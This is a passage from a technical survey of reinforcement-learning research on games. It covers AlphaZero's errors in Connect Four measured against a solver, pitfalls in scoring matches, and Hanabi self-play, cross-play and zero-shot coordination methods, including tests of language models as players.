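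The size of the gaps is uncertain. Boige and colleagues tried three settings for how much each method explores, and the largest worked best for both, so an even larger one might have improved either. Their networks were also small and, unlike image-recognition networks, did not use the board's grid structure. As a check, they graded a separately developed AlphaZero agent that used an image-recognition-style network and 600 rounds of search, and its result was comparable to that of their strongest agent.

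The advantage of search grew on larger games. Othello and nine-by-nine Go have no practical solver, so Boige and colleagues could only play matches against published agents that used 200 rounds of search. The value learner lost to these agents when it looked one move ahead, but the agents played better when its estimates replaced their own in the same search. This agrees with the Connect Four result, although matches can't show how far any of these players is from perfect play.

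### How far AlphaZero stays from perfect play

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026), Kong, Ram and Yu checked each of AlphaZero's moves against the same solver. They trained one version in the usual way and another to also prefer the moves that the solver labelled best in the training positions. Each version played 60 games against itself.

| | AlphaZero | AlphaZero with solver labels |
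|---|---|---|
| Games without a mistake | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Moves that match the solver | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Average number of moves before the first mistake | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Matches on 56 positions from random play | 58.9% | 76.8% |
| Lost positions that the same player went on to win | 14.4% | 17.4% |

Ordinary AlphaZero usually made its first mistake on move 1 or 2. The labels delayed the first mistake and raised the share of matching moves, but the agent never played a perfect game, even with a perfect teacher.

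This standard is stricter than the error rate that Boige and colleagues use. The solver scores faster wins higher, so a move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as a mistake. In one game that Kong and colleagues print, the second player's reply on move 4 still guarantees a win but takes one more disc than the best move. An agent could therefore win every game it should and still match the solver on well under 100 per cent of its moves.

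The same game shows how training targets can be wrong. The first player opened in the sixth column, which loses against perfect play. The second player gave up the win on move 10, got it back when the first player erred on move 11, and gave it up again on move 14. It then made a losing mistake on move 22, and the first player won on move 39. If this had been a training game, all of the first player's positions would have had "win" as their target, although that player was losing in five of them.

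The last row of the table shows how common this is. In ordinary AlphaZero's games, the player to move was in a lost position 814 times and went on to win from 117 of those positions. About one lost position in seven would give the network a wrong training target. The proportion was slightly higher with solver labels, so the extra supervision improved the moves without making the targets more accurate. Kong and colleagues suggest that weak training signals explain much of the gap between AlphaZero and perfect play, but say they have not isolated the cause.

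A short training run could explain part of it too. Each of their agents trained on 14,000 games, or roughly half a million positions, about one three-hundredth of the data used to train the AlphaZero agents in the study by Boige and colleagues. An agent that still errs on the opening move may need more games. The 56 random positions are also a small sample, and the whole gain from solver labels amounts to ten of them.

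### Two ways to get a meaningless match result

The first player wins Connect Four under perfect play, so a match in which one agent always moves first measures the first-move advantage together with any difference in skill, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. If agent A moves first in 100 games against agent B and wins them all, both may be playing perfectly, in which case B would have won all 100 if it had moved first.

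Swapping roles fixes this but leaves a second problem. An agent that always picks the move with the highest estimate plays the same move whenever it reaches the same position, so two such agents can play only two different games from the empty board, one with each agent moving first. Suppose A wins the first and draws the second. After 1,000 games with alternating roles, A's score is 0.5, and the usual formula for independent games gives a margin of error of about ±0.03. But these games are not independent, because they are 500 copies each of the same two games. If a slightly different training run had made either agent choose another column on move 3, the score could have been anything from −1 to 1. A language model that always gives its most probable answer has the same problem.

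Starting from many fixed openings varies the games without the loss of playing strength that random moves would cause. Each pair of agents plays every opening twice, exchanging sides between games. Boige and colleagues used 406 positions that arise after four moves, so each pair played 812 games. If an opening is a win for the side to move, each agent plays that side once, and an agent's average over the two games depends on how well both agents used the advantage.

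| A's result on the winning side | B's result on the winning side | A's average |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | 0 |
| Win | Draw | +0.5 |
| Win | Loss | +1 |
| Draw | Win | −0.5 |

The advantage of the position cancels out, leaving only the difference in play. An opening that both agents always win from the better side contributes 0 even if one agent plays better in other positions, so a set full of easy openings pulls every score towards zero. Mirror-image openings add nothing if the agents treat the left and right of the board alike. The agents of Boige and colleagues do this by averaging the network's output over the board and its reflection. Similarly, in solver games, an agent that starts from a lost position can't do worse than lose, so its mistakes there never count towards the error rate.

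The interval of ±0.04 around the value learner's score comes from five separately trained pairs of agents. It therefore includes variation between training runs, which can't be measured from 812 games between one pair. All five pairs played from the same 406 openings, so the interval doesn't include variation from the choice of openings.

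## Hanabi played by a team trained together

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, where only their partners can see them, so they need help to choose a move, whereas a Connect Four player can find the best move alone by looking ahead.

The deck has 50 cards. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Players hold five cards each in games of two or three, and four cards each in larger games. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

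- Give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight hint tokens. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that colour or rank in one partner's hand.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token, and draw a new one.
- Play a card and draw a new one. If the card is the next in its colour's stack, the team gains a point. If it isn't, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

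Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and everyone has taken one last turn. The maximum score is 25.

The team doesn't have enough hints to describe every card. When the deck runs out in a two-player game, the players hold ten cards and have one turn each, so at least eight cards stay in their hands. A team with a perfect score plays 25 of the 50 cards, so it can discard at most 17. It starts with eight hint tokens and can regain 17 from discards and four from completed stacks, since completing the fifth stack ends the game. That allows at most 29 hints. Identifying a card usually takes one hint for its colour and one for its rank, so 25 cards would need 50 hints if each hint covered a single card. A hint can cover several cards at once, but Bard and colleagues conclude that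 29 are still too few. In a five-player game, more cards stay in hands at the end, so the team has at most 22 hints.

### How one hint gets two cards played

Bard and colleagues work through a position from a four-player game. The yellow stack has reached 2, the white stack has reached 1, and the red and blue stacks are empty. The players have already discarded both green 2s. Player 0 is about to move, and Player 1 moves next. Player 1 holds a red 1 and a yellow 1. Player 2 holds a red 2, a yellow 3 and a blue 1.

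Player 0 could tell Player 1 which cards are 1s, but that would point out the useless yellow 1 along with the red one, so it is better to tell Player 1 which card is red. The hint conveys only a colour, but Player 1 can reason that Player 0 would be unlikely to use a token on a card that is no use yet, especially when Player 2 has a blue 1 worth pointing out. The card must therefore be playable, and the only playable red card is the 1, so Player 1 now knows both its colour and its rank.

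Experienced players also use a bolder move, called a finesse:

1. Player 0 tells Player 2 which card is a 2. It is the red 2, which doesn't fit on any stack yet.
2. The only 2 that anyone could play now is the white one, so Player 2 will take the card for the white 2 and plan to play it.
3. Player 1, who moves first, can see that the card is red and that Player 2 is about to make a mistake. The hint makes sense only if Player 1 holds the red 1 and can play it in time.
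4. Player 1 plays a card from a position the players can predict, such as the one drawn most recently. It is the red 1.
5. Player 2 plays the red 2, which now fits.

One token has led to two good plays, even though Player 1 received no hint. If Player 1 misses the implication, Player 2 plays the red 2 onto an empty stack, and the team loses a life and one of its two red 2s. When partners reliably point out playable cards, a player who receives no hint can also conclude that they probably have no playable cards.

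Computer programs can use denser codes than people can manage. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) explains a four-player code based on puzzles in which people must guess the colour of their own hats. Alice counts how many of the other three players' leftmost cards are playable, and her choice of hint signals whether the number is even or odd. If Carol's and Dan's cards are playable and Bob's is not, Alice signals "even". Carol sees one playable card, Dan's, so hers must be playable too. Dan reaches the same conclusion about his own card. Bob sees two playable cards and concludes that his is not playable. The hint tells all three players whether their leftmost cards are playable, in addition to its literal content. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015) introduced two strategies of this kind for Hanabi, one of which reached 25 points in 75 per cent of simulated games.

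### Why shared interests don't make learning easy

Hanabi players have no reason to deceive one another, but learning is still difficult because the value of a hint depends on how the partner responds to it. The right response depends on all the other situations in which the player giving the hint would give the same one.

Suppose a team uses red hints only to tell a partner which cards are red, but would do better if a red hint also meant "play your newest card". To discover this, one player must give red hints when the partner's newest card is playable, and the partner must respond by playing it. If each departs from its usual habit one time in twenty, both do so together only once in 400 times. When only one does, either the first player wastes a token on a signal that the partner ignores, or the partner plays an unknown card and may lose a life. Each agent therefore learns from its own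 experience that the new behaviour is bad, although the team would do better if both changed.

Bard and colleagues warn that common exploration methods, which try out single actions at random, can misjudge how useful a signal is. Unpredictable betting is part of good play in poker, but in Hanabi a partner who gives hints partly at random makes every hint harder to interpret. The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), a learning method designed with Hanabi in mind, explores by trying out complete deterministic rules instead of single random moves. All players keep track of what the current rule implies about the hidden cards, so even an experimental move has a definite meaning.

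Bard and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic agent, which learns a policy together with an estimate of how well the game is going, in 50 two-player runs. About a third of the runs stayed below 15 points and no longer seemed to be improving. Agents from runs with similar final scores had sometimes learned very different conventions. In one run, a colour hint meant that the partner could probably discard their fourth card, while in another, the colour indicated which card to play. Either convention works within a team, but the difference matters when separately trained agents play together.

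### The learning environment and its self-play test

Bard and colleagues released the Hanabi Learning Environment, a free program that runs the game, so that researchers could compare methods under the same rules. On each turn it gives an agent a string of bits describing what that player can see, and the agent returns the number of a move. A turn takes about 0.1 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which makes it practical to train for billions of turns. By default, the description includes everything past hints have established, such as that a card is not red, so the agent doesn't have to remember old hints. Researchers who want to study memory can switch this off. The program also includes tiny versions of the game with one or two colours.

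For the self-play test, Bard and colleagues proposed two categories, one limited to 100 million turns of training and one without limits. They asked researchers to publish the learning curves of all their runs, and to report the best run's average score over at least 1,000 games, its score distribution and its share of perfect games. Exploration is off during the test, so the agent always picks its top-ranked move.

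Reporting the best run favours methods with results that vary widely between runs, and researchers who have the compute for many runs. The published two-player score of the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a successor to BAD, comes from the best of 13 runs, whereas more recent papers often average over all their runs.

### Self-play scores from 2019 to 2026

The table gives two-player results. The first four rows come from Bard and colleagues. *Field-Time Transformers* (Fan and Farina, 2026) collects the next three and adds its own agent in the last row.

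| Two-player agent | Reported | Search during play | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2019 | No | 20.64 | 2.5% |
| Actor-critic agent | 2019 | No | 22.73 | 15.1% |
| SmartBot, hand-coded | 2019 | No | 22.99 | 29.6% |
| BAD | 2019 | No | 23.92 | 58.6% |
| SAD, better of two versions | 2019 | No | 24.08 | 56.1% |
| SPARTA | 2019 | Yes | 24.61 | 75.5% |
| Ataraxos | 2026 | Yes | 24.65 | 77.5% |
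| Field-Time Transformer | 2026 | No | 24.78 | 84.7% |

Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, trained for 100 million turns. The actor-critic agent trained for 20 billion and still scored slightly below SmartBot, whose author wrote its conventions by hand. BAD was the first learning agent in the comparison to beat the hand-coded programs in two-player games.

The next large gain came from search. An agent with search considers what its own hidden cards might be, then plays out each candidate move, assuming everyone continues with the team's usual policy. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* introduced Ataraxos, which guesses the hidden cards using a network trained on self-play games. In its Hanabi test, every player used 10,000 play-outs per decision. Facebook AI (2019) announced that its search-based agent was better than elite human players, based on the judgement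 of experienced players who had evaluated it rather than a measured contest.

Later work on search brought smaller gains. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) replaced part of SPARTA's search with extra learning during the game. According to *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022), this raised the best two-player score to 24.62, only 0.01 above SPARTA. The 2021 paper suggests that search had little left to improve because the starting policy was already so strong. It also explains why looking further ahead takes so much computation. Planning one move for each player would involve about 20²⁰ joint policies, because the plan has to include a reply to each of roughly 20 possible first moves.

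Fan and Farina got better results without any search by changing the neural network. Most Hanabi agents use a recurrent network (an LSTM), which compresses the whole game so far into one list of numbers. The Field-Time Transformer keeps a separate record for each colour and each rank, and relates each record to the others and to its own past. It scored only 0.12 points higher than Ataraxos, but its share of imperfect games was about a third lower, at 15.3 per cent compared with 22.5 per cent.

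They also trained an LSTM with the same method, the same number of turns and about the same computation per move. It averaged 24.55 and played 73 per cent of its games perfectly. This beats the 24.45 that Ataraxos scored without search, so the new network accounts for only part of the progress. Another version of their agent kept the separate records and saw the current cards, what past hints had established and the last move, but not the order of earlier moves. It still played 82 per cent of its games perfectly, so a two-player team can play well without long-term memory of who did what when.

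At this level, the 1,000 test games that Bard and colleagues set as a minimum are too few to compare agents reliably. The scores of Fan and Farina's two-player agent have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so an average over 1,000 games has a standard error of about 0.02. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.03, nearly as large as Ataraxos's lead over SPARTA.

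### How close the scores are to the ceiling

Van den Bergh (2015) found that some deals don't allow a perfect score of 25, even with ideal play. For example, if both red 3s are the last two cards in a two-player deck, the team needs three more turns to play the red 3, 4 and 5. Only two turns remain after the last card is drawn, so the red 5 can't be played.

A program that cheats by looking at its own cards is a better benchmark than the perfect score of 25. The open-source index Ecosyste.ms reproduces results over 20,000 deals for such a program and for a hat-guessing program called WTFWThat. The table compares them with Fan and Farina's agent, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

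| Players | Field-Time Transformer | Hat-guessing program | Cheating program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.78 (84.7%) | 22.52 (12.6%) | 24.82 (88.4%) |
| 3 | 24.96 (97.1%) | 24.79 (84.5%) | 24.98 (98.1%) |
| 4 | 24.95 (95.8%) | 24.94 (95.1%) | 24.97 (97.8%) |
| 5 | 24.86 (88.8%) | 24.92 (94.0%) | 24.96 (97.0%) |

With two players, the learned agent scores within 0.05 points of a cheating program that sees everything. That program may not use this information optimally, so the highest achievable score is unknown, but little room for improvement remains.

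The hat-guessing program is weak with two players because each hint has only one recipient. With more players, one hint informs several people at once, and for years no learning agent could match the program. Fan and Farina write that their agent's scores exceed every published result they know of, but their comparison leaves out the hand-coded programs. With five players, the hat-guessing program is still ahead. Bard and colleagues had already measured it at 24.89 points and 91.5 per cent perfect games in 2019, also above the learned agent's result. With four players, the program and the agent are almost level.

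### Zero, or the points made so far

Hanabi's published rules score a lost game as zero, but some researchers let it keep its points, which can change how teams rank. Suppose a careful team always scores 18, while a bold team scores 22 in four games out of five and loses its last life with 15 points in the fifth. The bold team averages 20.6 if lost games keep their points and 17.6 if they score zero, so it ranks above the careful team only under the first method.

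The scoring rule also changes which moves are right. Suppose a team with *s* points and one life left has a single turn remaining, and the player can try an unknown card that fits with probability *p*. If lost games keep their points, trying the card costs nothing. If they score zero, the attempt is worth *p* × (*s* + 1) on average and holding back is worth *s*, so the player should try the card only if

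*p* > *s* / (*s* + 1)

At 20 points, that means being more than 95 per cent sure. An agent trained under one rule and tested under the other would get such decisions wrong.

Bard and colleagues expect the choice of rule to matter little in self-play, because partners who trained together rarely misread each other, but they found that it matters a great deal when unfamiliar partners play together. A 2018 Hanabi competition let lost games keep their points, so its winner's average of 20.57 is not directly comparable with the scores in the tables above.

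The share of perfect games is the same under both rules, but it can rank programs differently from the average score. FireFlower, a hand-coded program whose author aimed for perfect games, achieved them in 52.6 per cent of its two-player games, against 29.6 per cent for SmartBot, but its average score was lower, at 22.56 against 22.99.

### Language models as Hanabi players

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (January 2026), Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues tested 17 language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. Each team consisted of copies of one model. Every model played the same ten deals with two, three, four and five players, or 40 games in all, and lost games kept their points. The researchers compared three kinds of prompt:

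- Watson describes the current position and what hints have directly told each player.
- Sherlock adds the colours and ranks that each card could still have, as worked out by the game program. It also gives strategy advice and asks the model to estimate probabilities before moving.
- Mycroft leaves out these deductions. The model writes its own notes on what every player knows and receives them back on its next turn.

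Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally averaged more than 13 points, while the others averaged less than 10. With the Sherlock prompt, Grok-3-mini reached 18.0 points with three players and 17.4 with four, and OpenAI's o3 beat it by half a point with two players. The extra help hurt almost all the models without extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, lost 4.1 points on average. Ramesh and colleagues found that simple instructions such as "always play the safe move" worked for these models, while asking them to calculate probabilities often confused them.

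The reasoning models had trouble keeping track of the game. When they had to rely on their own notes, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than with the Sherlock prompt, Grok-3-mini about 2.1 points lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 points lower each. The default description in the Hanabi Learning Environment removes this difficulty.

Small changes in the test also had large effects. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6 points with two players in an earlier benchmark, but 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt. In a side experiment with ten games per prompt, one early loss with 3 points lowered one average from 13.2 to 12.2.

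Counting the points from lost games raises some models' scores more than others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro often played boldly until it had one life left and sometimes lost that one too, while Grok-3-mini rarely lost lives. The Watson prompt also announced the final round, partly to encourage the last player to take risks. Taking risks makes sense under the study's scoring, but under the published rules a team with 17 points and one life left should gamble only if it is at least 94 per cent sure.

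To compare the models with humans, the researchers collected 80,699 games that players had logged on BoardGameGeek. The best models scored about as well as the lowest quarter of these games. The comparison is rough because players choose which games to log and may score lost games differently. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

#### Training a small model

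Ramesh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, which averaged 4.8 points with the Sherlock prompt. Before training, it misunderstood the opening, and in one printed example it concluded that no card could be played because no stack had been started. Imitating games by o3 and Grok-3-mini taught it to point out 1s early and play them, but raised its average by only about a point. With four or five players, it sometimes became overconfident and lost its lives early.

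Reinforcement learning helped much more. The researchers rewarded the model using o3's ratings of the possible moves in about 6,000 positions. They then tested it on five deals for each number of players, none of which it had trained on. Its average score rose to 12.3 with the Sherlock prompt and from 1.7 to 8.3 with Mycroft, both within about three points of o4-mini. Rewarding each move had also worked better than rewarding game results for the Qwen model trained on Leduc, although those ratings came from an exact solver and o3 was far from perfect.

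Training on Hanabi also improved the language model at another cooperative task, in which ten agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden target. Its success rate rose from about 61 to 72 per cent. Ramesh and colleagues also trained a multi-agent version of PPO from scratch on 64,000 games of Hanabi for each number of players, and its average score over any 6,400 games never exceeded 8.8. This comparison favours the language model, because agents trained from scratch usually need tens of millions of games.

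#### Mixing two models in one team

In the last experiment, one Grok-3-mini player joined a team of o4-mini players, using the Mycroft prompt. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, and the mixed teams scored in between. The stronger model raised the score by about 1.7 points even in five-player games, where it took only a fifth of the turns.

Ramesh and colleagues contrast this with specialised Hanabi agents, whose scores fall sharply when they play with partners trained separately. One likely reason for the difference is that the language models did not rely on private codes. They had learned from human text, received the same instructions, and mostly used hints for their literal content, so they had fewer conventions to misunderstand. Teams that score 11 to 15 points can also lose fewer points than teams that score 24. The experiment covers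 one pair of models, always with a single stronger player, and the scoring rule understates the harm when a misunderstanding uses up the team's last life.

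## Hanabi played with unfamiliar partners

In a simple coordination game, two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time with a copy of themselves. Their choice depends on chance events early in training, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine and average 0.11. They could have averaged 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, the only one that stands out from the rest.

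Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used Hanabi in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* to introduce the problem of zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must cooperate the first time they meet. The agents' designers may agree in advance on a training method but not on a policy, and they cannot rely on outside labels such as "the leftmost lever".

Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, like the nine equal levers, so a convention that gives each colour a different meaning has 120 equally good versions, one for each renaming. For example, one team may use the colour of a hint to say which of the partner's five cards to play, while another team learns the same code with the colours shuffled. If the shuffle is random, one colour in five keeps its meaning on average, and in 44 of the 120 cases none does. Hu and colleagues found clashes of this kind between trained agents.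 One agent hinted a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, and another took the same hint as an instruction to play the second.

### The cross-play matrix

Cross-play means testing together agents that were trained separately. For a two-player game, researchers train *S* agents with the same method and fill in a table with *S* rows and *S* columns. The entry *J*(*i*, *j*) is the average score when agent *i* moves first and agent *j* moves second. The diagonal holds the self-play results and all the other entries are cross-play results:

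self-play = (1/*S*) × Σ *J*(*i*, *i*)

cross-play = 1/(*S*(*S* − 1)) × Σ *J*(*i*, *j*), over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*

If two agents each score 24 with copies of themselves, their self-play score is 24. If they score 3 and 5 when paired with each other in the two seat orders, their cross-play score is the average, 4, and the gap is 20. A small gap alone doesn't show that a method is good, because agents that move at random have no gap.

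The entries of the matrix are not independent measurements. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle et al., 2026) describes a case in which three of eight training runs produced noticeably weaker agents. Those three take part in 18 of the 28 possible pairings, and the usual margin-of-error formula would treat these as 18 separate pieces of evidence. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each run in only one pairing when they calculate the error.

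### Other-Play: training under random relabelling

Other-Play changes self-play so that a convention based on arbitrary colour names stops working during training. It looks for the policy that scores highest on average with a randomly relabelled copy of itself:

maximise over π: E[ *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here φ is a random relabelling, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, relabelling makes a partner who chooses a 1-point lever equally likely to choose any of the nine, so choosing a 1-point lever earns 1/9 on average. Relabelling never changes the 0.9 lever, so Other-Play chooses it and earns 0.9.

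In Hanabi, the method works as follows:

1. Before each training game, the program draws a random renaming of the five colours for each player.
2. Each player's network sees the cards and hints under its own colour names, and the program translates its moves back into the real colours.
3. The players learn from the score as in ordinary self-play.

If one player hints red to mean "play your second card", the partner's network is equally likely to receive the hint as any of the five colors, so this convention cannot work. The hint still correctly identifies the cards of the hinted color, because the renaming changes the hint and the cards together.

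Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play method at the time. They also tested an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. For each method they trained 12 agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs.

| Two-player Hanabi, 12 agents per method | Self-play | Cross-play |
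|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The methods have nearly identical self-play scores, so measuring only self-play would have shown no difference between them. The prediction task alone raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play did, although it was not designed for that purpose. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards.

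Other-Play can't prevent conventions that don't depend on which colour is which. The worst partner among the agents trained with Other-Play alone used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This rule stays the same however the colours are renamed, but a partner who doesn't know it will lose lives. Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance, which is easy to write for Hanabi but may not be for other tasks.

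The researchers then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, without being told anything about either. The Other-Play agent's teams averaged 15.75 points and lost their last life in 45 per cent of games. The self-play agent's teams averaged 9.15 points and lost their last life in 85 per cent. Both agents played the same 20 decks, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 and worse on three. These averages include points from lost games. Under Hanabi's published rules, a lost game scores zero, so the self-play agent's teams could not have averaged more than 3.75 points, because they avoided losing in only three of their 20 games.

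### Off-belief learning: interpreting moves without conventions

A player told that a card is green knows its color for certain, but can infer that the card is playable only by assuming something about how the partner chooses hints. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) controls this assumption by training an agent to interpret all earlier moves as if they came from a known base policy. The agent also assumes that everyone will play the new policy it is learning from now on.

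Suppose the base policy picks moves at random. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond its literal content, so the agent starts with no conventions. Training then proceeds in these steps:

1. A separate network learns to guess a player's hidden hand from everything the player has seen, using games played by the base policy.
2. At each turn in training, the program draws a possible hand from this network and puts it in place of the real one.
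3. It applies the agent's chosen move to this imagined position and lets the partner reply with the current version of the new policy.
4. The points scored, plus the estimated value of the position at the agent's next turn, become the training target for the move.

The result is the level 1 policy. Repeating the process with level 1 as the base policy gives level 2, whose players expect hints to be useful because a level 1 player would give useful ones. Hu and colleagues prove that, in games where players take turns, each base policy leads to exactly one new policy if the method keeps a small amount of randomness in the choice of moves. In principle, separate training runs therefore arrive at the same conventions.

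They illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and Bob, who can't see the animal, tries to name it. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob gains 10 points for a right answer, loses 10 for a wrong one, and gains 0.5 if he declines to answer.

Self-play agents use the light as a code and score 10 with their own copies. Half of them learn that "on" means cat and half that it means dog, so separately trained pairs get 10 or −10 and average about 0. Under off-belief learning with a random base policy, Bob learns nothing from the light. Guessing would then be worth 0 on average, so he declines, and the team gets 0.5. Showing him the animal takes 5 points off the 10 for a correct guess, and the remaining 5 makes it the best option. All the level 1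 agents learned to show him the animal.

The assumption about future moves is essential. An agent that expected Bob to keep moving at random would value showing him the animal at about −4.8, so it would end the game for 1 point instead. In the experiments, agents trained simply to respond to a random partner did this.

Each Hanabi result below is an average over five training runs. The last column gives the score when playing with a bot trained to imitate human games from an online platform.

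| Two-player agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 teams play without any conventions. Their players knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. In another 28 per cent of plays they knew only the rank, and these cards were typically safe whatever their colour. Players at the next levels gain about three points by drawing inferences from what a sensible partner would do.

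The gap between self-play and cross-play grows slightly with each level, from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. Training is approximate, and Hu and colleagues attribute similar differences in the pet game to inaccurate estimates for situations that occur too rarely. Errors at one level then carry over to the next.

### High entropy regularisation

The methods above need either a list of symmetries or several rounds of training with an extra network. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) improved cross-play in Hanabi by raising a single PPO setting, the weight of the entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable play.

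A small game shows how agents trained by self-play can fail with unfamiliar partners. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. They score 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, they score 1. Agents trained by self-play learn to coordinate on the first or the second action for 2 points, but agents from separate runs average 0 together.

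With a large enough bonus, no run can settle on the first or second action, so each player chooses each of them with probability *p*. The first action then earns 2*p* − 2*p* + (1 − 2*p*) = 1 − 2*p* on average, and the third earns 1, so every run gives the third action the highest probability. After training, each agent always takes its most probable action, so any two agents score 1 together.

Forkel and colleagues prove that in every cooperative game of this general kind, if the weight of the bonus is above some threshold, learning leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate entry for every situation and that the learner follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered ordinary training, with finite steps and noisy estimates, but the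 researchers found a mistake in that part and now only conjecture that it is true. Neither the theorem nor the conjecture guarantees that the shared policy will be good.

It performed very well in Hanabi. The researchers trained four agents for each setting, except the five-player setting, for which they trained five. The higher weight is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five players.

| Players | Self-play, weight 0.01 | Cross-play, weight 0.01 | Self-play, higher weight | Cross-play, higher weight |
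|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A second network design, which processes public and private information separately, raised five-player cross-play to 23.59. The researchers had chosen a weight of 0.05 after comparing several, so they trained new agents for the final test to avoid reporting ones that had scored well by chance. Their version of off-belief learning reached 24.30 with two players after six levels, but each run took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor, compared with somewhat more than 40 for PPO.

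The method fails when good cooperation depends on near-certainty about the partner's actions. In a version of the pet game where Alice loses 8 points for showing Bob the animal, the best safe plan earns 10 − 8 = 2, while ending the game earns 1. But if Bob always guesses, showing him the animal beats ending the game only if he is right more than 95 per cent of the time. A bonus strong enough to prevent arbitrary codes also makes Bob err too often, so Alice learns to end the game. The same problem appeared in Yokai, a cooperative memory game in which players move face-down cards to group them by colour. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so strong that the agents could hardly learn the game.

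### Human-like test partners

Agents that cooperate with one another may still cooperate badly with people, but tests with people are slow and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four bots to stand in for human players, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

The researchers started with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, whose players follow a set of signals called the H-group conventions. They trained a network to predict the human player's move in each position. These imitators had not learned to handle positions that rarely occur in human games, so the three-player ones scored zero in about 70 per cent of games with their own copies. The researchers therefore trained them further by self-play with PPO, with a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy.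 This cut the share of zero scores to below 0.4 per cent.

The finished two-player bots predicted the exact human move 63 per cent of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points below the imitators. They gave hints about as often as people do and had a similar amount of information about the cards they played. The researchers had not yet tested whether playing with the bots is like playing with people, and the bots represent only players who use this family of conventions.

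Entrants to the challenge don't receive the partner bots. They register an experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games through an online service, which makes it hard to tune an agent to these bots. Entrants may train on only 3,079 human games, because the challenge is meant to reward methods that learn from little human data.

| Average score with the human-like bots | Two players | Three players |
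|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation followed by regularised self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| PPO self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| The bots with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

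Off-belief learning scored highest in the two-player table without using any human games. The small dataset limits the methods that do use them. When Dizdarević and colleagues gave the best-response method an imitator trained on all the games, its two-player score rose from 19.41 to 22.59, close to the bots' own score.

The language model DeepSeek-R1 had no training specific to Hanabi. A description of the conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, but its median score was still zero, so its teams lost all their lives in at least half of their games. It ranked first with three players, but its lead was small and the comparison did not include off-belief learning. It also played 100 games instead of 1,000, so that ranking is uncertain.

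Another way to make agents more flexible is to change how they read the game. Agents usually receive a string of bits whose layout depends on the number of players. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) instead describes positions and moves in words. Its agent, R3D2, reads both with a small language model and estimates the value of each legal move separately, so one network can play games with two to five players and learn from all of them at once.

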